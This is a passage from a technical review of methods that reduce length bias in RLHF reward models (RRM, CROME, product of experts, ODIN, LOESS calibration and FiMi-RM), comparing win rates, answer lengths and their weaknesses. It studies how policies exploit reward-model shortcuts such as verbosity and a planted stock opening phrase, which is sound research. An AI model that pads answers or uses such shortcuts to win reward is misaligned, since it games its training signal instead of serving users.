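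Real datasets presumably contain a mixture of bias and useful length, and the mixture differs between prompts. Overcorrection would do most harm where the user needs a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues list overcorrection, where a remedy for one bias makes the policy's answers worse, as one way such remedies can fail. They also prove that scores computed on a fixed set of answers cannot reliably distinguish overcorrection from success. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) proposes ALBM, a method that makes the preferred length depend on the prompt.

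Choosing pairs by difficulty worked no better than choosing them by length. Singhal and colleagues also kept only the half of the data on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, in case a few easy pairs were causing the bias. The correlation on WebGPT stayed at 0.67, and the resulting policies did worse than standard PPO on two of the three datasets.

All of these results come from one base model, with no repeated training runs reported. The only check at a larger scale, training reward models with 13 billion parameters, improved accuracy only slightly. Balancing gave a promising result on Stack, but the result did not reproduce on the other two datasets.

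### Adding answers to other prompts

Augmentation keeps the original pairs and adds new ones. The simplest version reuses existing answers. Singhal and colleagues paired the rejected answer to a prompt with the chosen answer to an unrelated prompt, and labelled the first as the winner because it at least addresses the question. Rejected answers tend to be shorter, so choosing the longer answer will usually be wrong on these extra pairs, and a reward model has to use the prompt to get them right.

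Adding 25% more data in this way cut the reward model's correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. The policy's answers on WebGPT shortened from 230 tokens to 139 at about the same quality, but its answers on RLCD grew from 94 to 112 and won only 44% of comparisons, even though the reward now depended less on length.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed the idea much further in *RRM* (robust reward model) and gave it a causal justification. They suppose that a preference label can depend both on how well each answer meets the needs of the prompt and on artefacts that belong to the answers alone, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary preference data cannot always separate these influences. If better answers are always longer, a reward model that counts tokens fits the labels as well as one that assesses content.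 Pairing the same answers with a different prompt separates them, because the artefacts stay the same but the answers are no longer relevant.

In practice, Liu and colleagues shuffled the dataset twice, so that each prompt came with its own two answers and four answers to other prompts. This gives 14 new pairs per prompt:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own answers faces an answer to another prompt, and the prompt's own answer wins.
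- In six pairs, both answers belong to other prompts, and the label is a tie.

Suppose the prompt asks how vaccines work, and two answers borrowed from other prompts explain how to bake bread, one in 100 tokens and one in 300. Both are useless here, so a reward model that prefers the longer one incurs a loss. Most of the new pairs are so easy that a model would learn little from them. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but slightly shorter on average in the new data.

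An advantage of the method over balancing is that it does not try to remove length preferences that depend on the prompt, such as wanting long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, because it treats them as part of quality. But the formal claim that training on the augmented data breaks the link from artefacts to labels is stronger than the procedure can support, because the data still includes the original pairs with their original skew. A flexible reward model could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic but still use it when both answers address the prompt, which is the only case that matters in policy training. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

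The experiments suggest that this did not happen to any great extent. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and an augmented one from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open chat model with 9 billion parameters. They generated five answers to each prompt with the same chat model, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained a policy with DPO on those pairs. With the augmented reward model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The raw win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so most of the 19-point gain depends on the length correction. Still, it is reassuring that the raw rate did not fall when answers became 29% shorter, and that scores on MT-Bench rose from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10.

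The augmented reward model also did better at picking the best of 64 sampled answers. Its choices averaged 1,770 characters and had a length-controlled win rate of 62.8%, compared with 2,992 characters and 40.5% for the ordinary model. When reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma ranked the larger model's answers, augmentation raised the win rate from 47.3% to 60.4%.

The ties contributed little. Without them, the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, its answers were just as short, and its overall MT-Bench score was slightly higher. Nearly all the benefit came from pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one. This makes the causal explanation of why the method works less convincing, although it does not count against the method itself.

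Because the added pairs do not target length specifically, they may also reduce the reward model's reliance on other shortcuts. That would be useful, because Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length alone pushed a policy towards overconfidence. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on another shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data. The ordinary reward model then tended to pick answers that opened with the phrase, and the model trained with the added pairs did so less. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the trained policies expressed more confidence or agreed more readily with the user.

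The method also has drawbacks. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The labelling rules also work only if a rejected answer is still acceptable for its own prompt. If annotators rejected it because it was dangerous, the new pairs train the reward model to prefer it to a harmless irrelevant answer, and to treat a safe and an unsafe answer as tied when both were written for another prompt. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest filtering the pairs for safety.

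The DPO result comes from one base model, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that pairing answers with those from other prompts is effective. Later work at Google DeepMind, where most of the RRM team worked, trained three base models with the method and found higher RewardBench accuracy each time. Neither study shows that the large drop in answer length would recur with another policy.

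### Rewriting answers to change one thing at a time

Comparisons that use answers to unrelated prompts are coarse, because the reward model can usually reject those answers on topic alone. Language models can now write more precise comparisons, in which two answers to the same prompt differ in one respect.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, the later DeepMind method. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash list the attributes that make an answer to a given prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrite existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The better version in each pair became the chosen answer. The reward model learns from these pairs what makes an answer good, but it could easily learn to reward length too, because adding a missing fact makes an answer longer.

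To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues also placed the same two answers under an unrelated prompt and labelled them a tie. The loss for a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. It is smallest, at about 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model can satisfy both kinds of pair only if it values the added fact where it is relevant and ignores the added length where it is not. All the versions of CROME with ties did better than the version without them. Ties may matter more here than in RRM because the rewritten pairs themselves link quality to length.

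Srivastava and colleagues support CROME with a theorem, but it assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a superficial one. Length violates that assumption, so the evidence on length bias has to come from experiments. They tested two types of reward model on each of three base models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. CROME beat their retrained version of RRM on average RewardBench accuracy in all six cases, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Most of the improvement was in safety and reasoning, and accuracy on hard chat questions fell in three of the six cases. In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time, and the rest were ties.

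These results are good evidence that CROME makes the reward model more accurate, and they cover more base models than the other results in this section. The tests were not designed to measure whether CROME shortens answers, so they are weak evidence about length. The main experiments train no policy and report no answer lengths, and the GPT-4 comparisons do not correct for length.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) targeted length specifically in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, presented at AAAI. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant. One kept an answer's meaning but changed its length, for instance by removing filler and repetition. The other kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing details or substituting other information. A separate classifier checked that the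 meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended.

The variants are first used to test for bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer $A$ to a short answer $B$, and $A'$ has the meaning of $A$ at the length of $B$. If the model prefers $B$ to $A'$, its original preference seems to have depended on length. Kim and colleagues called a pair biased when more than half of such comparisons reversed the original preference, and 47% of their pairs met this criterion. They had selected pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, so this figure is weak evidence about preference data in general.

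For each biased pair, the reward model was trained to prefer $B$ over $A'$. It was also trained to prefer an answer over a version of it with the same length but worse content. The resulting set contained about 412,000 pairs.

The main weakness is that Kim and colleagues replaced the original preference labels with a reward model's scores, assuming that these scores reflect content when the answers are the same length. A poor reward model may not score content accurately at any length, and the base models were weak. The main reward model scored 48.6% on RewardBench before training on the new pairs and 50.6% after, where guessing would score 50%. On Chatbot Arena votes where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. It went from strongly favouring the longer answer to choosing at about chance, which shows that its length bias shrank but not that it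 had learned to recognise better content.

The policy results are better than these scores suggest. With PPO on OpenLLaMA-3B, the length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 18.97% with the ordinary reward model and 37.18% with the retrained one. The raw win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, while average length fell by 45%, so the length correction cannot easily explain the improvement. These percentages are not comparable with those for RRM, whose opponent was GPT-4. All the policies also use the same small, dated base model, and Kim and colleagues report no task-accuracy results alongside these win rates.

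Brevity alone does not seem to explain the gain. Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with their own version of ODIN, which gives the reward model a separate length component. That policy's answers were about as short but won only 11.3% of comparisons. Yet when Liu and colleagues built ODIN on Gemma, it came within about four points of RRM's length-controlled win rate, so the ranking of these methods may depend heavily on the base model and the implementation.

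## Reward models with a separate length component

Developers can leave the preference pairs unchanged and give the reward model a separate component that learns about length, then remove that component before training the policy.

### A small model that absorbs length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts, which combines models by multiplying their predictions. They trained an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters as the main expert and a "bias-only" expert with 560 million parameters on the same pairs.

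Suppose the main expert scores answer $y_1$ above answer $y_2$ by $d_m$, and the bias-only expert does so by $d_b$. Under the Bradley-Terry model these gaps correspond to win probabilities of $\sigma(d_m)$ and $\sigma(d_b)$. Multiplying them, and rescaling so that the two possible outcomes add up to one, gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\sigma(d_m)\,\sigma(d_b)}{\sigma(d_m)\,\sigma(d_b)+\sigma(-d_m)\,\sigma(-d_b)} = \sigma(d_m+d_b)$$

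So the combination adds the two gaps, and training fits the sum to the labels. When $y_1$ is the chosen answer, the training signal that reaches the main expert has size $1-\sigma(d_m+d_b)$, which is the probability the combination still gives to the rejected answer. Suppose the main expert scores both answers equally ($d_m=0$) and the bias-only expert scores the longer answer higher by 2. If the labeller chose the longer answer, the signal is 0.12, compared with 0.50 for a main expert training alone. If the labeller chose the shorter answer, it is 0.88. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs where length predicts the wrong choice, and learning length itself would do little to reduce the loss.

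This loss has no length term. To encourage the small expert to learn length, Shen and colleagues gave it a higher learning rate and added random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. The noise obscures an answer's meaning but leaves its token count unchanged. For PPO they kept only the main expert, because the small one was meant to absorb the length bias and would reward the policy for it. They also trained a policy on the small expert alone, and its answers were about as long as those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

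Across three starting models and two prompt sets, policies trained with this method always wrote shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, but longer ones than the starting model. The effect was clearest for Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. On the Helpful and Harmless prompts, its average answer grew from 513 to 689 with the ordinary reward model and to 586 with the main expert. (The unit is probably characters, because the figures exceed the 512-token cap on answers.) PPO with the ordinary reward model lengthened the other starting models' answers by at most 40 characters, so there was less inflation to reduce.

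Shen and colleagues compared the quality of the two Alpaca policies directly, counting ties as half a win. The policy trained on the main expert won 57.5% of comparisons according to human annotators, 61.4% according to AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators and 59.6% according to GPT-4. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for length cannot explain these wins. But the human evaluation used a limited number of samples. People also preferred the same policy to its starting model just 54.2% of the time, so ordinary PPO may have been a weak baseline.

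The small expert may have learned more than length. In one ablation it predicted held-out preferences with about 67% accuracy, nearly matching an ordinary reward model. Always choosing the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time on a related split of the same data, by the count in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). If the 67% figure is right, the expert had also learned something about content, which Shen and colleagues then discarded. However, a separate comparison of model sizes lists only 56.4% for a 560-million-parameter expert, which length alone could explain.

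The main expert's scores still correlated with length, at 0.15 for Alpaca compared with 0.18 for the ordinary reward model. For BLOOMZ, another starting model, the figures were 0.30 and 0.39. Ordinary PPO had lengthened Alpaca's answers by a third but BLOOMZ's hardly at all, so this correlation poorly predicted how much the policy's answers would lengthen.

There is little independent evidence on the method. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses it as a baseline and reports a higher length-controlled win rate for its own method, but developers of a rival method have less reason to tune a baseline carefully.

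### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, replaced the second model with a second output layer, and used a loss that specifies which output should follow length. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a feature vector $h(x,y)$, and two linear "heads" each turn that vector into a score:

$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q\,h(x,y), \qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L\,h(x,y)$$

Here $r^Q$ is meant to measure quality and $r^L$ length. The ranking loss is the usual reward-model loss applied to their sum:

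$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Only the sum matters to this loss, so it does not determine how the heads divide the work. A length loss does that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head does not correlate with it at all.

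An orthogonality loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the two weight vectors towards a right angle. When they are at a right angle, moving the features in the direction that raises the length score leaves the quality score unchanged. Setting $W_Q$ to zero would also satisfy this loss but make the quality head useless, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. The full loss is a weighted sum of the ranking loss, the length losses for the chosen and rejected answers, and the orthogonality loss. All four terms had a weight of 1 in the main experiments.

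For reinforcement learning they keep only $r^Q$. Suppose answer $A$ is long and gets 1.0 for quality and 1.2 for length, while the shorter answer $B$ gets 1.4 and 0.3. The sum favours $A$ by 2.2 to 1.7, which may match what a labeller chose, but the quality head favours $B$. If the length head stayed in the reward, the policy could collect its score by writing more. (Bu and colleagues do put it back, with a weight that depends on the prompt.)

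Chen and colleagues prefer ODIN to penalising length during reinforcement learning because the right penalty size depends on how reward and length vary together, which changes as the policy changes. ODIN also adds no new setting to tune at that stage.

### ODIN at matched length

The experiments started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Chen and colleagues trained the reward models on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no critic. ReMax compares the reward of a sampled answer with that of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely token.

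The comparison used many policies per method, trained with different settings, rather than one. Quality was plotted against average length, and each method's front is the best quality its policies reached at each length. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 40% wins and 25% losses give 65.

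Chen and colleagues ran a larger tuning search for the baselines than for ODIN. They varied the learning rate, the weight of the KL term and the limit on PPO's update size, and also tried length penalties and reward clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a fixed value. Tighter update limits raised the PPO front by about 2.5 points, while a heavier KL term restrained length but also lowered the score. Length penalties helped less than ODIN. With both algorithms, ODIN's front was above the tuned baseline's at every average length from 210 tokens up (Vicuna's own average was 220). Comparing the best runs favours the method with more of them, so the larger search should have helped the baselines.

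In a smaller human study, eight students compared ODIN policies with length-penalised policies of about the same average length. They made three comparisons, at lengths near 220, 238 and 265 tokens, with 60 prompts each. The students preferred ODIN in all three, by a wider margin at greater lengths.

ODIN showed no sign of reducing accuracy on tests with known answers. At matched average lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens, ODIN policies scored 34.6% to 34.7% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 33.7% to 33.9% for policies trained on the ordinary reward model and 32.7% for Vicuna. On DROP, a reading test, ODIN was ahead by 0.2 to 0.7 points. On MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, ODIN was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind, always by less than half a point. These differences are too small to show that ODIN improves accuracy.

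This is better evidence of quality at equal length than most methods have, but it has gaps. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the fronts show each policy's score against the starting model, so no judge directly compared an ODIN policy with an unpenalised one. All the policies also started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Because Chen and colleagues varied the settings to cover a range of lengths, a developer cannot tell from the fronts how much shorter answers will be in a single run.

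### Later implementations

Other researchers have since used ODIN as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. Bu and colleagues trained it on WebGPT, again starting from Vicuna-7B and using PPO. GPT-4o then compared the ODIN policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model. It preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 31%, and the rest were ties.

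ODIN showed no apparent improvement over ordinary training here, but the comparison does not test Chen and colleagues' claim of an advantage at equal length. Bu and colleagues compared the policies at the same training step, when ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's 261. The result can even be read in ODIN's favour. The starting model, which averaged 198 tokens, did far worse than ODIN against the ordinary policy, winning 16% of comparisons and losing 50%. ODIN therefore seems to have achieved most of the benefit of training with 8 extra tokens instead of 63.

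The ODIN policy that Kim and colleagues trained had a length-controlled win rate of 12.19%, compared with 18.97% for the ordinary policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that the starting model had scored 16.97%, so training with ODIN made the model worse. The run or the implementation may have failed, or the reward model may have learned little except length, since the ordinary version scored no better than chance on RewardBench. Removing length from such a model would leave mostly noise to optimise. Either way, the result is weak evidence about how ODIN performs with a competent reward model.

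Zhao and colleagues tested it on two newer base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They used each reward model to pick the best of eight sampled answers and to relabel 8,000 existing pairs for DPO. They always compared the resulting answers head-to-head with the starting model's.

| | Length-controlled win rate (%), ordinary → ODIN | Raw win rate (%), ordinary → ODIN | Characters, ordinary → ODIN |
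|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, best of eight | 68.3 → 71.4 | 73.8 → 75.6 | 638 → 512 |
| Gemma, best of eight | 62.9 → 63.5 | 65.8 → 65.2 | 756 → 684 |
| Qwen, DPO | 58.6 → 58.9 | 61.7 → 63.2 | 1,089 → 1,044 |
| Gemma, DPO | 57.4 → 58.0 | 59.8 → 61.2 | 1,135 → 905 |

Answers became 4% to 20% shorter across the four settings, and the length-controlled win rate never fell. But three of the four gains in win rate are below one point, and Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the results suggest that quality held rather than improved. Neither use of the reward model optimises against it as hard as PPO does. The original finding, a higher front under PPO and ReMax, still has no direct replication.

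### Whether a score uncorrelated with length measures quality

ODIN assumes that once the quality head's score no longer correlates with length, the score measures only quality. This assumption fails if the correlation doesn't capture all of the length bias, or if removing the correlation also removes real information about quality.

On OpenAssistant test data, ODIN reduced the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's $\tau$) from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality head makes better use of content. But they also report separate accuracies for pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which it lost, from which one can calculate how often each reward model scored the longer answer higher. The table also gives this rate for the later versions, calculated using the share of WebGPT labels that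 Singhal and colleagues reported.

| How often the longer answer comes out ahead (%) | Labels | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Chen and colleagues | 66 | 78 | 73 |
| Helpful and Harmless subset, Zhao and colleagues (Qwen) | 58 | 65 | 63 |
| Helpful and Harmless subset, Zhao and colleagues (Gemma) | 58 | 69 | 63 |
| WebGPT, Bu and colleagues | 56 | 73 | 48 |

In the original experiment, a quality head almost uncorrelated with length still gave the longer answer the higher score in 73% of pairs. This is possible because the length loss compares answers to different prompts. As written, it computes one correlation over a batch's chosen answers and another over its rejected answers, so each prompt contributes only one answer to each correlation.

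Suppose one prompt asks for an essay and has a chosen answer of 600 tokens and a rejected answer of 500, while another asks for a fact and has a chosen answer of 60 tokens and a rejected answer of 40. If both chosen answers score 1 and both rejected answers score 0, the score does not change with length among the chosen answers or among the rejected ones. But within each prompt, where the link between length and score matters for policy training, the longer answer scores higher.

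Given the 73%, a correlation near zero is not enough to show that the quality head ignores length. A Pearson correlation can also miss non-linear effects, which Zhao and colleagues' own method tries to fit. The 73% does not prove that the head is biased, however, because longer answers may often be better in this dataset, and an accurate score can follow the better answer more consistently than noisy labellers do.

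On WebGPT, ODIN did stop favouring the longer answer, but the loss of accuracy was larger there. Bu and colleagues report a fall from 62.2% to 57.9%, and falls of four to five points with two other base models. As with balancing, part of this loss is unavoidable, but if good answers are longer on average, the head also loses information about quality.

A simple calculation shows how much. Let $q$ be an answer's true quality and $\ell$ its length, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. Among scores that do not correlate with length, the one that follows quality most closely is

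$$s = q - \rho\,\ell$$

and its correlation with quality is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For $\rho = 0.3$ this is 0.95, and for $\rho = 0.6$ it is 0.80, so a moderate link between quality and length costs little in overall accuracy. The direction of the error matters more. With $\rho = 0.3$, if two answers are equally good and one is two standard deviations longer, the longer one scores 0.6 lower. A policy trained on $s$ gains by shortening an answer whenever the loss in quality is smaller than this bonus for brevity. Perfect decorrelation would then penalise length, much as balancing the data can. Zhao and colleagues list the assumption of zero correlation as a limitation of their own method.

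Bu and colleagues' policy results suggest that the problem is real. The ODIN policy won 26% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 40% on prompts where the original labellers had chosen the longer answer, but won 30% and lost 22% where they had chosen the shorter one. The labellers' choice between two answers is only a rough sign of how much detail a prompt needs, and a judge's preference for length could account for part of the 40%. That preference would not explain ODIN's better results on the other prompts, where removing length from the reward seems to have helped.

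## Subtracting a fitted length effect from the reward

Product-of-experts training and ODIN both require a new reward model. It takes less compute to keep an existing one, estimate how its scores change with length, and subtract that effect. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this without further training or new labels, using only a collection of answers that the reward model has already scored.

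### Estimating the curve

Huang and colleagues suppose that each score has two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward without length bias, and $b$ is a bonus that depends only on the answer's length, measured in characters. The bonus can't be observed directly, so it is estimated from the average score of answers at each length. This works if long and short answers are equally good on average, because any trend in the average score must then come from the bonus. The estimate also requires enough answers at every length and a bonus that changes gradually with length.

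To draw the curve they use local regression, known as LOESS or LOWESS, which does not assume any particular overall shape. The steps for finding its value at a given length are:

1. Take the third of the dataset whose lengths are closest to the given length.
2. Give each of these answers the weight $\big(1-(d/d_{\max})^3\big)^3$, where $d$ is its distance from the given length and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such distance in the group. An answer halfway to the edge of the group has a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge has a weight of 0.
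3. Fit a straight line to the weighted scores and read off its value at the given length.
4. Refit three times, each time reducing the weight of answers whose scores are far from the curve.

The corrected score is the original score minus the curve's value at the answer's length. Correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on a single CPU.

Unlike a fixed length penalty, the curve adapts to the scale of each reward model's scores. A penalty of 0.001 per character may overwhelm one model's scores and hardly affect another's. When Huang and colleagues tried that penalty on the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models, it made no difference for most of them because the rewards were so large.

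### How the correction reaches the policy

The correction comes after reward-model training, but it still changes what the policy learns, because the corrected scores decide which answers count as chosen and rejected. Huang and colleagues scored five sampled answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

The table shows how this could work for a prompt with four answers. The curve values come from the whole dataset, not just from these answers.

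| Answer | Characters | Original score | Curve | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 1,500 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| D | 2,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With the original scores, D is chosen and A is rejected, so DPO would make the 2,000-character answer more probable and the 500-character answer less probable. After the correction, A is chosen and C is rejected. D still scores higher than C because D's original score was above average for its length.

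### The original results

Huang and colleagues first tested this correction on 33 reward models with RewardBench. The correction raised the average score by 2.93 points, and the few models that got worse lost about a point at most. The average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

RewardBench is a favourable test for this method, however. The shorter answer is correct for 60% of the benchmark and 90% of its hard chat questions, so lowering the scores of long answers tends to improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the curve by different constants before subtracting it, 1.4 worked best, which is an overcorrection by their own assumptions. The gain of 2.93 points therefore shows that the reward models favoured length more than this benchmark's labels do, but not that the corrected scores would suit prompts where the longer answer is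 usually better.

The policy results are more relevant. Huang and colleagues trained two open chat models with DPO, using two reward models, FsfairX and GRM.

| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%), original → corrected | Characters, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8 → 51.4 | 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0 → 50.5 | 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8 → 69.5 | 2,365 → 1,798 |
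| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2 → 70.5 | 2,106 → 1,780 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by about 7 points for Gemma and 9.5 for Llama, and answers became 15% to 24% shorter. The win-rate gains depend on a single judge and on AlpacaEval's length correction, but they exceed the three or four points that a change in answer length alone might produce.

Huang and colleagues also measured average performance on eight benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following. Ordinary DPO with FsfairX lowered Gemma's average from 63.7 to 55.3. Correcting the rewards reduced this loss, so the shorter answers did not make the model less accurate on these tests than ordinary DPO did.

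It is less clear that the fitted curve itself made the difference. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character came within about two points of the curve's length-controlled win rate for Llama with GRM and for Gemma with FsfairX. That penalty happened to suit these reward models, and the curve's main practical advantage may be that developers don't have to search for a suitable penalty.

Subtracting only 60% of the curve still gave each of the four policies more than half of the full gain. Huang and colleagues suggest adjusting this fraction when the assumption that quality doesn't depend on length fails, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer. But a single fraction cannot suit a dataset in which some prompts call for detail and others for brevity.

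### FiMi-RM: learning the curve during training

Zhao and colleagues also fit a curve, but use it to retrain the reward model instead of correcting its scores afterwards. Their method, FiMi-RM (2025), has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** They train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs and let it pick up a length bias.
2. **Fitting.** They hold the reward model fixed and train a small network to predict its scores from the token count alone. The network has about 6,400 parameters and never sees the text.
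3. **Debiasing.** They train the reward model to keep predicting preferences while removing its correlation with the small network's output. Every eight steps they switch between the two models, so that the fitted curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

If $f(|y|)$ is the small network's output and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\big|\rho\big(r, f(|y|)\big)\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}} = \mathcal{L}_R + \big|\rho\big(r, f(|y|)\big)\big|$$

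where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual reward-model loss. The first loss updates only the small network, and the second only the reward model.

Unlike ODIN, this method requires the reward to be uncorrelated with a learned function of length, rather than with length itself. Suppose answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0. These scores have zero correlation with length, so ODIN's length loss would not penalise them, even though length predicts them perfectly. A network that outputs 0, 1 and 0 for these lengths would have a correlation of 1 with the scores, so the debiasing loss would penalise them.

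The curves that Zhao and colleagues found levelled off at about 100 tokens, and some then fell slightly. But it is doubtful that modelling this bend helps much. When they replaced the network with a straight line, the length-controlled win rate in best-of-eight selection fell from 72.6% to 71.7%, and the selected answers were slightly shorter. That gap is no bigger than an inconsistency in the paper's baseline, which is given as 68.25% in one place and 69.25% in another. A polynomial curve did worse than the straight line.

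Zhao and colleagues tested the method with the Qwen and Gemma models described in the previous section, then tested Qwen in three more settings. The first used SimPO, a variant of DPO that normalises for length. The second used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The third used RLHFlow, a more varied preference dataset. All win rates are against the starting model.

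| | Length-controlled win rate (%), ordinary → FiMi-RM | Raw win rate (%), ordinary → FiMi-RM | Characters, ordinary → FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, best of eight | 68.3 → 72.6 | 73.8 → 76.4 | 638 → 543 |
| Gemma, best of eight | 62.9 → 66.7 | 65.8 → 67.8 | 756 → 534 |
| Qwen, DPO | 58.6 → 62.2 | 61.7 → 67.3 | 1,089 → 757 |
| Gemma, DPO | 57.4 → 59.5 | 59.8 → 61.6 | 1,135 → 773 |
| Qwen, SimPO | 53.7 → 55.0 | 58.7 → 58.8 | 711 → 549 |
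| Qwen, GRPO | 58.8 → 67.4 | 72.7 → 75.9 | 1,285 → 999 |
| Qwen, best of eight, RLHFlow | 62.0 → 66.6 | 68.7 → 71.7 | 1,627 → 1,595 |

Answers became shorter in all seven settings, by 2% to 32%, and the raw win rate never fell, so the length correction in the evaluation probably did not produce the gains. In the first four settings, FiMi-RM also had a higher length-controlled win rate than ODIN, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. The GRPO result is especially useful because reinforcement learning optimises more strongly against a reward model than choosing among eight answers does.

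The evidence on task performance is thinner. After DPO, scores on MT-Bench rose from 4.4 to 4.8 for Qwen and from 3.5 to 4.0 for Gemma. On IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, accuracy rose by 1.6 points for both, but only to between 19% and 20%, so these were weak policies. Zhao and colleagues did not test factual or mathematical accuracy and report no repeated runs. The training schedule also complicates the comparison. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, but many of FiMi-RM's steps train the small network, so its reward model receives over a third fewer updates. An ordinary reward model trained for equally few updates might also have had a weaker length bias.

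### What happens within a single prompt

In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' LOESS correction to five reward models and used the corrected scores for best-of-N selection. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction seemed to work very well by the usual measure, the correlation between reward and length over answers pooled from all prompts. The average strength of this correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

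The correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was evidence against the correction. After the correction, this correlation was negative on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models, which means these models now tended to prefer the shorter of two answers to the same prompt. For three of the four, the correlation was also stronger in absolute terms than before.

A pooled correlation can vanish in this way because it mixes variation between prompts with variation among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get longer answers and higher scores than others. Suppose one prompt asks for a fact and another for an explanation, and each has two answers. For simplicity, the fitted curve is a straight line.

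| Prompt | Tokens | Original score | Fitted line | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 100 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Fact | 200 | 1.10 | 1.35 | −0.25 |
| Explanation | 500 | 3.10 | 2.85 | 0.25 |
| Explanation | 600 | 3.20 | 3.35 | −0.15 |

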